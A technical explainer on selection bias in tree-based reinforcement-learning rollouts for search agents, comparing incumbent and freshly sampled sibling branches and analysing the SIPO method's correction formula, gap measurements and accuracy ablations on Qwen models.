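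A high-ranking incumbent is therefore usually an unlikely turn, while a fresh sibling is usually an ordinary one. Suppose that in some context the agent writes a common search query 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time. The common query leads to success 60% of the time, and the rare one 30%. If the method branches only where the incumbent is the rare query, the incumbents succeed 30% of the time and the fresh siblings 54%. If the rare query instead succeeded 80% of the time, the fresh siblings would average 64%, and the incumbents would be ahead by 16 points. The bias can go in either direction, depending on whether surprising turns are worse or better than ordinary ones.

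Fu and colleagues compared the advantages of incumbents and fresh siblings early in training. The incumbents did worse, with an average gap of −0.0756 (95% interval −0.0961 to −0.0555), in units of roughly one standard deviation of the reward within a tree. For comparison, the gap between two fresh siblings from the same context was −0.0008, with an interval that includes zero.

The fresh–fresh gap is close to zero because neither sibling has an advantage on average, but individual fresh siblings can still have different results. In one example, three branches share 1,096 tokens of research into where the drummer Peter Criss grew up. One fresh sibling finds the right answer, Williamsburg, while the other answers Park Slope and the incumbent answers Brownsville.

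That comparison is a useful check on the software, since a gap would mean that some later step treats the siblings differently. It is an imperfect control here because the two gaps come from different training configurations. AT²PO-style trees with one fresh sibling per branch can't provide a fresh–fresh pair. The fresh–fresh interval is also 11 times narrower than the other one. Narrowing an interval that much would take about 120 times as many pairs if individual differences varied equally in both cases.

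SIPO standardizes surprisal before subtracting the penalty, which keeps the penalty's strength from varying as the policy changes. Without this step, a penalty of 0.05 per sibling would equal half a standard deviation when the raw spread is 0.1, but only a twentieth when the spread is 1. SIPO also samples two new siblings at each of three branch points instead of one at each of six. Both arrangements give 22 complete responses per question, including the ten initial responses, after two rounds of branching.

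The remaining change corrects the incumbents' values. It assumes that standardized scores follow a normal distribution and that the expected result changes linearly with the score, with slope $a_2$. The incumbent with the $r$-th highest score among $n$ candidates should then differ from a fresh sibling by about $a_2\,h(r,n)$, where

$$h(r,n)=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-r+0.625}{n+0.25}\right)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. SIPO subtracts this difference:

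$$\tilde V=V-w\,\hat a_2\,h(r,n)$$

The experiments used a strength of $w = 1$. SIPO estimates the slope $\hat a_2$ from all candidates in the previous batch, including those it didn't select. With 20 candidates, $h$ is 1.87 for the highest score and 0.59 for the sixth-highest. If the slope is −0.06, the top incumbent's value rises by 0.11 and the sixth-highest incumbent's by 0.04.

To test the formula, Fu and colleagues compared its predictions with 1,536 pairs of incumbents and fresh siblings from 256 trees. These figures use the raw reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

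| Incumbent's rank | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1695 | −0.1112 |
| 2–3 | −0.1184 | −0.1029 |
| 4–6 | −0.0753 | −0.0500 |
| All | −0.1054 | −0.0778 |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the gaps and that they are larger for higher ranks, but its overall prediction is about a third too large. Chance could explain that overall difference. For trees with 21 to 30 candidates, however, the interval for the difference excludes zero, so the formula probably overcorrects there.

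The incumbent's own value may not need correcting, because selection by surprisal depends on what the agent wrote, not on what happened afterwards. In the example above, the rare query does succeed only 30% of the time, and the policy should learn that. But a plain average of one incumbent and one fresh sibling gives the parent a value of 42%, when the policy succeeds from there 54% of the time. Raising the incumbent's value by 24 points corrects the parent's value, but it also removes the reason to discourage the rare query. SIPO uses the corrected value both for the incumbent itself and in the parent's average. One could instead correct only the value passed to the parent.

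Selecting an incumbent because it failed also selects for bad luck after the decision, so its measured value is too low even as an estimate of the step itself.

The accuracy results combine all of these changes. The scores below are averages over four sets of questions that require several facts, for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the three changes | 42.98 |
| Standard scale only | 44.43 |
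| Two fresh siblings only | 43.39 |
| Correction only | 43.36 |
| Standard scale and two fresh siblings | 44.78 |
| All three | 46.58 |

The correction added 0.38 points alone and 1.80 points on top of the other two changes. This difference could be a real interaction, but each version was trained only once. Fu and colleagues also reported the best of 12 checkpoints for each run, which again inflates results by picking the highest of several noisy scores. Much of the inflation should cancel because all versions were scored this way, but differences of half a point mean little.

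The starting version is also a weak baseline. SIPO beat it by 3.60 points, but in the paper's main comparison AT²PO scored 45.83 with the same model, only 0.75 points behind SIPO. With two Qwen3 models, SIPO led AT²PO by 1.31 and 1.45 points. SIPO processed 20% more training tokens than the starting version and took 5% longer. All the experiments involved answering questions by searching Wikipedia. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that correcting the bias caused the gain in accuracy, so the measured gap is better evidence than the scores.

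### Fresh siblings and random branch points

Using only fresh siblings removes the difference in histories without a statistical model, but each pair then needs two new continuations instead of one.

Rare mistakes are also harder to catch when both siblings are fresh. If the policy makes a particular mistake 5% of the time and we branch just before an incumbent that contains it, a fresh sibling avoids the mistake and gives a useful comparison 95% of the time. With two fresh siblings, exactly one contains the mistake only 9.5% of the time. The incumbent is therefore usually worth keeping for preference pairs built under identical sampling settings, although fresh siblings are safer for estimating the value of the prefix.

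Neither change affects which prefixes enter training. To control for this selection, some branches can start at random points in randomly chosen responses. *ReCon* (2026), which trains models to handle conflicting information, branches from failed responses where uncertainty rises sharply. This rule gave better accuracy than branching at random points in the same responses or at the points of highest uncertainty. The comparison shows that the rule finds more useful branch points, but it doesn't measure the bias from using failed responses, because the random points came from failed responses too.

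Random branches also make reweighting possible. A rule that always takes the six most surprising turns never selects the others, so reweighting can't correct for their absence. If the developer reserves some branches for random turns, every turn has a known chance of selection and can be weighted by the inverse of that chance. A turn with a 60% chance gets a weight of about 1.7 and one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20, and such uneven weights add a lot of noise.

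Random branches used only to detect a problem don't need to be numerous. With results near 50%, about 1,250 independent pairs are enough to measure the gap between incumbents and fresh siblings with a standard error of 2 points. A gap of 8 points, like the one in SIPO's trees, would be clear. But random branches waste more rollouts than selected ones on siblings with the same result. The extra waste may be small where the selection rule is weak. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the selection score and actual disagreement between siblings was at most 0.11, and slightly negative in some settings.

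Generating new data after each update keeps the prefixes and step values current, but it doesn't remove selection within a round. A rule that selects surprising turns will also select them from the new responses. The resulting gap may change in size or even sign as the policy learns, so a correction estimated at the start of training can't be assumed to hold later.
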